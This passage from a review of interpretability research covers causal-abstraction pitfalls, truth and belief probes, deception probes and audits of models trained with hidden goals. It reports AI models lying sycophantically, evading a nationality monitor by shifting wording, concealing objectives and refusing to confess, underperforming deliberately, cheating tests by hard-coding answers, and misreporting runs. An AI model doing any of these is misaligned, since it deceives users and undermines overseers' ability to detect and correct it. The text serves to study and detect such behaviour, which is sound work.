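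They are right that the check can reject a good direction. Their objection to the measure is weaker here, because GPT-2 normally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in that preference, measured in log-odds, lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even if the model still gives the right answer.

The better evidence for an illusion is that the model's preference hardly changed when researchers set everything in the layer to what it would be for a different sentence. Wu and colleagues could reply that the layer really contains two signals about the names, which normally cancel out, and that the search separated them. Makelov and colleagues seem right to find this implausible, because nearly every layer of this type between two parts that communicate would have to contain such a pair. Either way, the direction can't explain how GPT-2 normally chooses the name,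 since it has an effect only when researchers separate it from the rest of the layer.

### With a flexible enough map, anything fits

The map from algorithm to network can be more complicated than a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can fit any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The main further assumptions are that every input produces a distinct activation at every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

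Those two assumptions roughly explain why. Because an activation identifies the input it came from, a powerful enough map can compute what the algorithm would do after a swap. It can then produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map itself computes the answer, just as an overly powerful probe can compute a label.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it from limited data, and the researchers describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But they also trained flexible maps on Pythia language models, using a task like the one with Mary and John. For networks with random weights, interchange accuracy on held-out examples reached 100%. The researchers could also fit the algorithm to two small trained models that could not do the task. When they restricted the maps to linear ones, which correspond to directions, accuracy approached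 100% only for the trained model that could do the task.

Restricting the map to directions therefore restores some of the test's value, but only if networks store the relevant information along directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks do, so the restriction is a reasonable assumption about language models, but the test itself can't justify it.

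Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that directions can be misleading too. They tested a made-up rule that a verb should be plural if its subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule, but Pythia-1b had one direction that separated men from women and another that made the next verb singular or plural. A linear map between them let the subject's gender control the verb, so the model seemed to follow the rule.

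The same thing happened with carrying the one, which is a much more plausible step. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers used a slightly flexible linear map to find a "carry" that passed the swap test well. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random dimensions instead, it averaged 99.12%. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that it never used the map's dimensions. But the researchers could also link the direction that detects a carry to changes in the answer other than ten, and no sensible method of addition would do that.

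In another of their examples, whether a text was about food or entertainment could steer a judgment of whether it was positive or negative. A developer could make the same mistake in the refund case. If one direction separates conversations about money from others, and another makes answers leave things out, a search could link the two, and she could label the result "deception". She could check by running the same search on a nonsense rule, such as that the model hides exceptions from customers whose names begin with M. If the nonsense rule passes about as well, passing is little evidence that the search found deception.

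### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Even without such a link, the tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

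The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logical steps such as "and" and "or" in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers then started from the two algorithms above and looked for places in the network where every matching swap gave a matching output. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

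These numbers exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may do the same calculation twice, in which case both explanations are right. The fact that two different algorithms passed perfectly is harder to dismiss.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, since they do many things, though nobody can count the interpretations of a language model. But the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits.

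Someone who wants only to predict and control the small network can reasonably ignore which explanation is right, because the network has only four basic inputs and every explanation predicts the right output for all of them. But a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. One explanation of its refund answers might be that it hides exceptions to save the company money, and another that it gives short answers to customers who sound hurried. Both could fit every transcript the developer has tested and still predict different answers to the next patient customer who asks for a refund.

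### Stating the exact quantity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from February, propose that researchers state the exact quantity they are trying to estimate before they describe what they found. They distinguish questions about what goes together, what happens on average after a change, and what would have happened in a particular case. For the refund probe, the quantities might be:

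| Question | What the developer would estimate |
|---|---|
| Does the score go with deception? | How often a deceptive refund answer scores higher than an honest one, in a named collection |
| Does the direction affect deception? | The average change in the share of answers that leave out an exception when she removes the direction, over a named set of questions |
| Did the direction cause this reply? | Whether this reply would have been different if she had removed the direction and kept everything else the same |

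The score of 0.97 measures only how closely the probe's output correlates with deception. If removing the direction cuts omissions from 60 to 15 in 200 answers, the developer also knows the direction's average effect on those questions. She still doesn't know whether the direction affected the reply this customer received.

Joshi and colleagues think claims about single cases are mostly impossible to verify without specially controlled data. That seems too pessimistic when the case is a single reply from a model. Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a developer can rerun the same conversation with the same random choices but with the direction removed. She would still have to decide what counts as keeping everything else the same, because a change in one layer alters every later one.

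Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half used language that could suggest more than the method had established. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. The review was a pilot study, and its result depends on how much we read into verbs such as "encodes". But the wording matters to someone who reads that a model "has a deception mechanism" when the experiment showed only that adding a direction produced more false answers.

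### Deception, sales talk or bad news

Joshi and colleagues distinguish using steering to control a behaviour from finding the model's own representation of a concept. A direction that makes a model more honest gives the developer control over honesty. To say that the model represents honesty there, the developer would need to show that the direction works across different kinds of input and affects little else. Ideally, it would also combine with other changes as an algorithm predicts.

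Suppose she adds the "deception" direction to the customer-service model and also counts things that aren't deceptive:

| | Normally | With the direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading refund answers | 2% | 30% |
| Refund answers that sound like a sales pitch | 5% | 80% |
| False statements when filling in a tax form | 2% | 2% |

If she had counted only misleading refund answers, she would have concluded that the direction controls deception. The other rows suggest that it controls sales talk, which produces misleading answers when the subject is a refund but has no effect when it is a tax form. Removing the direction might still protect customers from misleading answers, but a high score on a tax form would be no reason to suspect a lie.

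The original label would have better support if misleading statements became more common in refund answers, tax forms and job references, while sales talk and honest bad news stayed the same. The developer could then rule out tone and topic as explanations. But the direction might still represent playing a liar, as an actor does, and counting false statements would not distinguish that from trying to deceive the customer.

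## When does a readout deserve the name "belief" or "deception"?

A customer-service model may say something false because it is mistaken, because it is playing a role, or because it wants the customer to believe it. Only the last is deception, and to recognise it we need to know what the model believes. Researchers have been trying to read models' beliefs from their activations since about 2022.

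### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like:

- Accuracy: readouts of the state are mostly right about matters the model ought to know.
- Coherence: the readouts fit together. A high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low score for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
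- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the state to decide what to write, as people draw on their beliefs to decide what to do.

A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining and interpret her views on monetary policy later.

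They ask for uniformity mainly for our convenience. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But we could not then use a readout tested on cities to learn what the model believes about a job applicant. So if a probe fails on a new subject, we have good reason to distrust it there, but only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs about that subject.

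To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Use is the hardest condition to test. Researchers know that a model should follow a plural subject with a plural verb, but they don't know what it should do with a true belief, because true beliefs also help a model mislead people.

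### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. It fell even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had seemed to meet the accuracy condition only because the test sentences were so alike.

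Another approach is to train a probe for coherence, which doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Burns and colleagues did this in 2022. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give the penalty they used, where p is the score for a statement and q the score for its negation:

penalty = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 get 1.13. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also penalises reasonable uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so 0.5 and 0.5 would be sensible scores, but they get a penalty of 0.25.

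Hess and Levine extend the idea to any number of related statements. Suppose a probe gives 0.3 to "warm and rainy", 0.2 to "cold and rainy" and 0.8 to "rainy". If every day is either warm or cold, the first two should add up to the third. The nearest scores that do are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The incoherence is the distance between the two sets of scores, here 0.03 when measured as the sum of squared differences. A large distance might mean that the model has no settled belief about the weather, or that the probe is reading the wrong thing.

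Coherence can't identify a belief without the other conditions. A probe that detected what is true in some consistent work of fiction would be perfectly coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that the probes of Burns and colleagues gave unreliable answers on sentences reworded using negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded from probes and interventions that large enough models "linearly represent the truth" of statements. But the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation based on two directions they found in models from several families. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when a statement is negated.

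A small example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a general one and a reversing one. In an early layer, a true affirmative statement gives (1, 2), a false one (−1, −2), a true negated statement (1, −2) and a false negated one (−1, 2). In a later layer, the general number is 2 and the reversing number 1, with the same pattern of signs. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn weights of about (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later one:

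| Statement | Score in the early layer | Score in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 5 | 5 |
| False, affirmative | −5 | −5 |
| True, negated | −3 | 3 |
| False, negated | 3 | −3 |

In both layers the probe is perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on, but in the early layer it gets every negated statement wrong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in a real model. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those facts, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked well only in the middle layers.

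The general direction has since done well on simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it on Qwen3-32B and then tested it, without refitting, on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The direction's AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it typically found only half of the statements it should have, which matters to anyone who wants to act on a single score.

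### One truth direction or many?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity more directly. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

They then collected cases of sycophantic lying by asking the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time with a biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these replies. Some of the replies may not have been lies, since a model might reasonably update its view after hearing from someone with a doctorate in the subject.

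A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work everywhere to those that work for a single subject. They may be right, but this doesn't give us a readout we can use in a domain where nobody has labelled any examples, which is what we wanted a uniform readout for. Sycophancy was such a domain for the earlier probes. Ying and colleagues also warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

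Training the 70B model to be a chatbot also changed the result. Probes for the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it. So a probe that works on one version of a model may do worse on the next.

Probes that point in different directions can still give nearly the same scores, so different directions alone don't show that a model has several notions of truth. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5). They point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. But if the second number in the activation always stays within 0.01 of zero, their scores never differ by more than 0.1. Real activations are a bit like this. In the model Ying and colleagues studied, activations had 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. When they gave more weight to the directions in which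 activations vary more, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

To test whether a model uses these directions, they also steered a smaller model along them while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of the probability of right answers to that of wrong answers, by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered it by about 7%. Perhaps the model doesn't use the general direction, and a probe finds it only by combining several directions that the model does use. But this is weak evidence, because the effects are small, the questions were all factual, and the general direction had been fitted partly to sycophancy.

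Truth probes therefore meet the four conditions unevenly. They are accurate on settled facts, and researchers have largely fixed the failures on negated statements that made them incoherent. They are uniform across many subjects but not all, and the evidence is weakest that models use the representations the probes detect. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

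### Popular opinion and expert opinion

A probe that classifies every test claim correctly might still be detecting something other than what the model takes to be true. Researchers can train and test probes only on settled claims, and most settled claims are also widely believed, endorsed by experts and easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as one property the probe might be detecting instead, and Friedman and Duede give "being widely believed by experts".

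Popular opinion is the easier rival explanation to rule out, because we know many popular errors. For example, many people wrongly believe that "people use only ten per cent of their brains". If a model rejects this myth in conversation and plans a biology lesson that corrects it, but the probe still gives the sentence a high score, the probe is detecting how popular the claim is.

We can't do the same with today's experts, because we rely on them to tell us which claims are true. Coherence helps a little. Experts believe neither that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even nor that it is odd, so a probe for "experts believe this" should give both claims a score near 0, whereas a probe for the model's degrees of belief should give both about 0.5. But a probe for how likely experts consider a claim would also give both about 0.5 and be just as coherent.

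Facts on which no expert has an opinion make a better test. Suppose a customer mentions that her suitcase weighs 19 kilograms, and the model has to work out whether she owes a fee. If a direction separates true from false statements about the suitcase, it isn't detecting what experts say. It might still be detecting what someone said in the conversation, so researchers could also include a reading of 24 kilograms from the airport's scales. If the direction marks 24 as the true weight, and pushing it back towards 19 makes the model waive the fee, "belief" starts to seem a reasonable name.

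Some models may form beliefs by deferring to experts, as most people do about how the liver works. If a model relied on what experts say in all its reasoning and planning, there would be little difference between representing expert opinion and believing it. The distinction matters when the model represents expert opinion but behaves as if something else were true.

### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede mainly object that existing probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A nurse may treat a patient as allergic to penicillin because an old note lists the allergy, even though she thinks the note is probably wrong. Her acceptance affects what she does and fits with her other assumptions, and people can accept claims on any topic, so acceptance could meet much the same conditions as belief.

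Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If someone asks a nurse out of curiosity whether a patient is allergic, she will say that he probably isn't.

Researchers could look for the same difference in a model by showing it the note and asking it either to choose a drug or to estimate how many of the clinic's patients really have allergies. If a probe's score for "the patient is allergic" is 0.9 when the model chooses a drug and 0.2 when it makes the estimate, the probe is probably detecting acceptance. If the score is 0.2 in both cases and the model avoids penicillin anyway, the probe is a better candidate for a measure of belief.

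Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself. That is a fair criticism of current truth probes, which researchers mostly train on isolated sentences with nothing at stake, but it doesn't show that probes could never detect the difference. A more serious difficulty is that a language model's beliefs may depend on the prompt. The nurse's opinion of the note doesn't change when she picks up a prescription pad. With a model, a change from 0.2 to 0.9 might mean that it accepts a claim it doesn't believe, or that the new prompt has changed its belief.

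### A log of thoughts or a pattern in behaviour

These difficulties have led philosophers to disagree about where to look for a model's beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks we should look inside the model and wants interpretability to recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. His best argument is that a list of active concepts leaves out the most important information, which is how the concepts combine and what attitude the model takes toward the result. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, an active "earthquake" concept doesn't show whether the model believes an earthquake has happened or has one as its goal.

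Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He admits that current methods are a long way from this, partly because most probes test one claim at a time. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not supply the Eiffel Tower, so the edit did not produce a normal belief.

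Friedman and Duede want to start with behaviour across many settings. Whether a state is a belief, an acceptance or a desire depends on how behaviour changes with the evidence and the stakes, which a probe's score on isolated sentences can't show. They draw on a similar argument from neuroscience, that researchers can't understand what a brain is doing without studying behaviour carefully.

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons to look for beliefs inside a model rather than relying on its behaviour. Behaviour is a better guide to human beliefs than to a model's, because we can test what a person believes by offering her bets for money, which a model can't collect. Researchers can also inspect and change every number in a model. Finally, behaviour is least informative when a model can detect that it is being observed.

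Daniel Dennett's view makes the internal state less important. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) presents it as the view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This pattern in behaviour can be real even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For example, a chess program may regularly use discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent who expects this will play better. But each attack may come from a separate search, with no internal state that stands for "discovered attack".

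We can't predict behaviour from beliefs without also knowing what the system wants. We can usually assume that animals want food and safety. But if a model says that a ticket is not refundable, it may believe this and want to help the customer, or believe the opposite and want to save the company money. Both explanations predict the same reply. A follower of Dennett can answer that they would predict different behaviour in other situations, for instance when the refund would cost the company nothing. Smith and colleagues accept that some questions about the exact content of a belief may have no answer.

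Dennett's account of belief seems the best of the three because it explains why we are interested in beliefs at all. But it implies that a model could believe something without having a readable state for it. "The model believes the ticket is refundable" might be true while a probe labelled "belief" detects something else. To justify the label, researchers would have to show that the readout predicts the model's behaviour in new settings better than the transcript does. This requires the varied settings that Friedman and Duede ask for. The same test would give Chalmers's project a way to show that an entry in the log is correct.

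### What counts as deception in the training data

Deception requires more than belief. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Few training sets for deception probes use that definition.

To train most deception probes, researchers have a model produce the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, and train the probe to tell the two apart. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead trained probes on true and false statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and tested them on ten sets of deceptive replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used replies from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying answers, and counted a reply as a lie if researchers had told the model to deceive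 and the model got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* remarks that several probes presented as deception probes were in effect trained to detect lies.

These definitions disagree about ordinary cases. Here are four things a customer-service model might do:

| What the model does | Says something false | Contradicts what it says elsewhere | Tries to make the customer believe something false |
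|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the fare rules correctly but hides an exception | No | No | Yes |
| States an old rule that it takes to be current | Yes | No | No |
| Plays a crooked ticket agent in a staff training exercise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says no ticket is refundable, to save the company money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe trained on the first definition could classify every row correctly by that definition and still miss the hidden exception, which was the developer's worry in the refund case. If all the training examples are like the last row, we can't tell from them which of the three properties the probe has learned.

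### Results on unfamiliar lies

A probe trained on easy cases also needs to work on the cases people care about. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where a model might deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives the example of insider trading, in which the model plays a trading assistant that can act on an illegal tip and then has to explain itself to its manager.

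Researchers have read the results differently. Ying and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such probes generalise remarkably well to strategic deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites it as a case in which probes responded to scenarios related to deception. Both readings may be correct, because a probe that responds whenever a story involves secrets and illegal trades will flag many liars in such stories, but also an honest assistant who reports the tip.

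*The Geometry of Lies* also reports probe results on the 72,863 replies in Liars' Bench, which come from four models and seven datasets. On a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge, a probe trained on instruction pairs failed to detect the lies. A probe read just after the model had answered "No" to the question "Was your last response deceptive?" also failed. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded. The information was therefore decodable, but probes trained on the usual examples did not decode it.

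Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the model's output probabilities. Only the fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, still did well, scoring 0.82 where guessing gives 0.5. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

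One response is to use more varied training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) combines 28 families of examples, most of which add a follow-up question to an existing dataset. The model may answer the first question honestly and lie in the follow-up, or the reverse. This design is sensible because a probe can't succeed on the follow-up just by detecting that the first answer was a lie.

Another option is to use several probes instead of one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares the probe that does best on average with the best probe for each dataset. But the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how every probe did on it, so it was bound to look at least as good. A developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't choose that way. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites earlier work that gives some support for using several probes.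 That work found that different types of deception can have different representations, though some overlap heavily.

### Why real deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. An animal can mislead others without planning to. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner believes. We could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical.

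They give the example of a model trained to summarise loan applications. It earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to hide its reasons or had simply acquired a habit of writing that way.

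Role-play causes a second problem. One test casts the model as a secret agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who probably wrote prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction and assuming that the reader would know.

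The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the secret agent prompt and others like it, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They suspect that the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case its false answers were not lies. Ying and colleagues mention a related finding from 2025. When researchers told models to deceive, truth probes followed the answer the models had been told to give instead of the truth.

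The obvious remedies have similar weaknesses. Researchers can label as deceptive only those cases where the plan appears in the model's written reasoning, but then they can't test whether a detector catches plans that don't appear there. Cooney acknowledges a version of this problem in his own tests, where he could verify a model's hidden belief only if it was visible in the model's reasoning. This favoured the detector that read the reasoning. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they still need a way to check that the model believes it.

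Smith and colleagues' argument is convincing for models that only talk, but less so for models that act, as they partly concede, because a model's actions can contradict its words. In the browser-game case, we can label Claude's report of its runs false without a theory of belief, because Claude had no means of running the game. Researchers could test whether the report was deceptive by replaying the session with a user who can see every command. If the model then stopped claiming to have run the game, that would suggest deception, as it would if a dog stopped whining once its owner no longer believed it. If the model made the same claim anyway, habit would be the better explanation. This test wouldn't settle every case, since changing the prompt might also make the model more careful, but it would help researchers collect at least some examples with better labels.

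### When two deception probes disagree

Suppose the developer in the refund case runs a second probe on the same reply. The first probe, trained on instruction pairs, scores it 0.97, and the second, trained on true and false facts, scores it 0.04. If the model quoted the rules correctly but hid an exception, each score may be right by the standard of its probe's training data. If the model hid nothing, the first probe is wrong under any of the definitions.

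Ying and colleagues built a dataset where disagreement is almost guaranteed. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements, and they counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. This result reflects the labels more than the model. If someone asks a friend to pretend to be a liar and the friend says that Paris is in France, most people would say he had failed to play the game, not lied.

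When thermometers disagreed, physicists could conclude that some were wrong, because water in one bath has one temperature. Nobody has shown that deception is a single property inside a model, so we can't conclude that either probe is broken just because the two disagree. Averaging their scores would be a mistake, because the result of about 0.5 would look like uncertainty about one question when the developer may have clear answers to two different questions.

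She could give each probe a name that covers only what its labels support, such as "instructed-lie score" or "false-statement score". These names are clumsier than "deception", but they make a score harder to misread. A manager who sees a low deception score will probably conclude that the customer got an honest answer, but calling it a false-statement score leaves room to ask whether the model left something out.

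## How can a readout be validated before it is relied on?

A name like "instructed-lie score" is narrower than "deception", but the developer still has to show that it accurately describes what the probe measures. The most direct way is to calibrate the probe on cases where she knows the true answer. Because nobody knows everything that a large language model represents, researchers build networks with known contents, or ask questions about ordinary networks that they can also answer without the probe.

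### Networks with known contents

Researchers can write a small program and convert each step directly into a network's weights. Suppose the program reads a line of brackets and counts how many are still open. The researchers know which activation holds the count because they put it there. If a tool labels that activation "length of the line", the label is wrong, however well it fits the examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2023 test of this sort, in which researchers checked a tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its parts by running it on a simple model that followed a known algorithm.

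Compiled networks provide the most certain test of a readout, but they resemble language models the least. Nobody can write out a program for deceiving a customer and compile it, and a network that learns from data may store information much less neatly than a compiled one. So a tool that works on compiled networks may still fail on a chatbot.

Researchers can also train an ordinary language model to hold a secret or pursue a goal, then see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice biologists study. One group trained models to give clues about a secret word, which the auditor then tries to name. The known answer is less exact here, because researchers know what they trained the model to do but not how it does it or what else it learned. For example, a model trained to recommend one airline might also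 have learned to write like an advertisement.

Researchers can validate a readout without modifying the model by testing it on questions with agreed answers. For example, they can agree on whether a hint changed a model's answer, because they can delete the hint and ask again, but they may never agree on whether the model is secretly planning something. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test whether these autoencoders can reveal that a hint misled a model, and whether they can detect when a model fabricates something without saying so. Such benchmarks are limited to questions that someone can answer without the tool.

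### Can auditors find a planted goal?

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model, and three found it. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features helped, but it was one of several techniques, so we can't tell from the outcome how much the features contributed.

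Human teams can't play the same game twice, because by then they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

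| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, using prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, using prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, using prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Chat alone did fairly well because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious in ordinary replies. None of the three best tools used activations.

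Tools that read or change activations helped with one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Average success on these models was 46.9% with the five tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

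An audit can fail even when the readout is right. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty caused a different problem, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have. An audit therefore tests the tool and the investigator together, so a developer checking a readout's accuracy should also score the readout separately.

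There is also evidence that examining a model's behaviour alone can be insufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Are planted goals easier to find than natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a goal by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This may leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not. If a decoder keeps mentioning submarines when the user asked about gardening, an auditor can guess that someone trained the model on examples about submarines.

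*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how easy the search can be when the objective is already known. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in each of two models. When they ranked features by how strongly each was associated with the planted objective, the right feature came first in all six runs. They made the ranking by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with transcripts that didn't, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective can't do.

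Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used different methods to plant the same harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI investigator then tried to identify the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average across the models they had trained on examples of a quirk, but only 10.8% of the time where they had mixed the examples into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise.

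This supports the objection, but the same study suggests that planted quirks can be hard to find. The researchers trained a second set of models to imitate the ordinary replies of the first set. These "students" picked up the quirks too, but the investigator identified the quirks only 16.3% of the time. This may be because the usual training examples are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace, whereas the students were trained only on normal-looking replies. Diluting the usual examples with unrelated text didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons, the investigator's success rate fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

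These models were small, and the best results mostly came from comparing a model with its version from before the quirk was planted, which an auditor may not have. Szablewski and colleagues also reported the better of the results from two layers, as did *How to train your model organism* (2026) when repeating the activation oracle test. An auditor who got different answers from two layers wouldn't know which to believe.

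Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short piece of code and said in 26 of 30 replies that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The code called the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names seem to have caused most of the errors.

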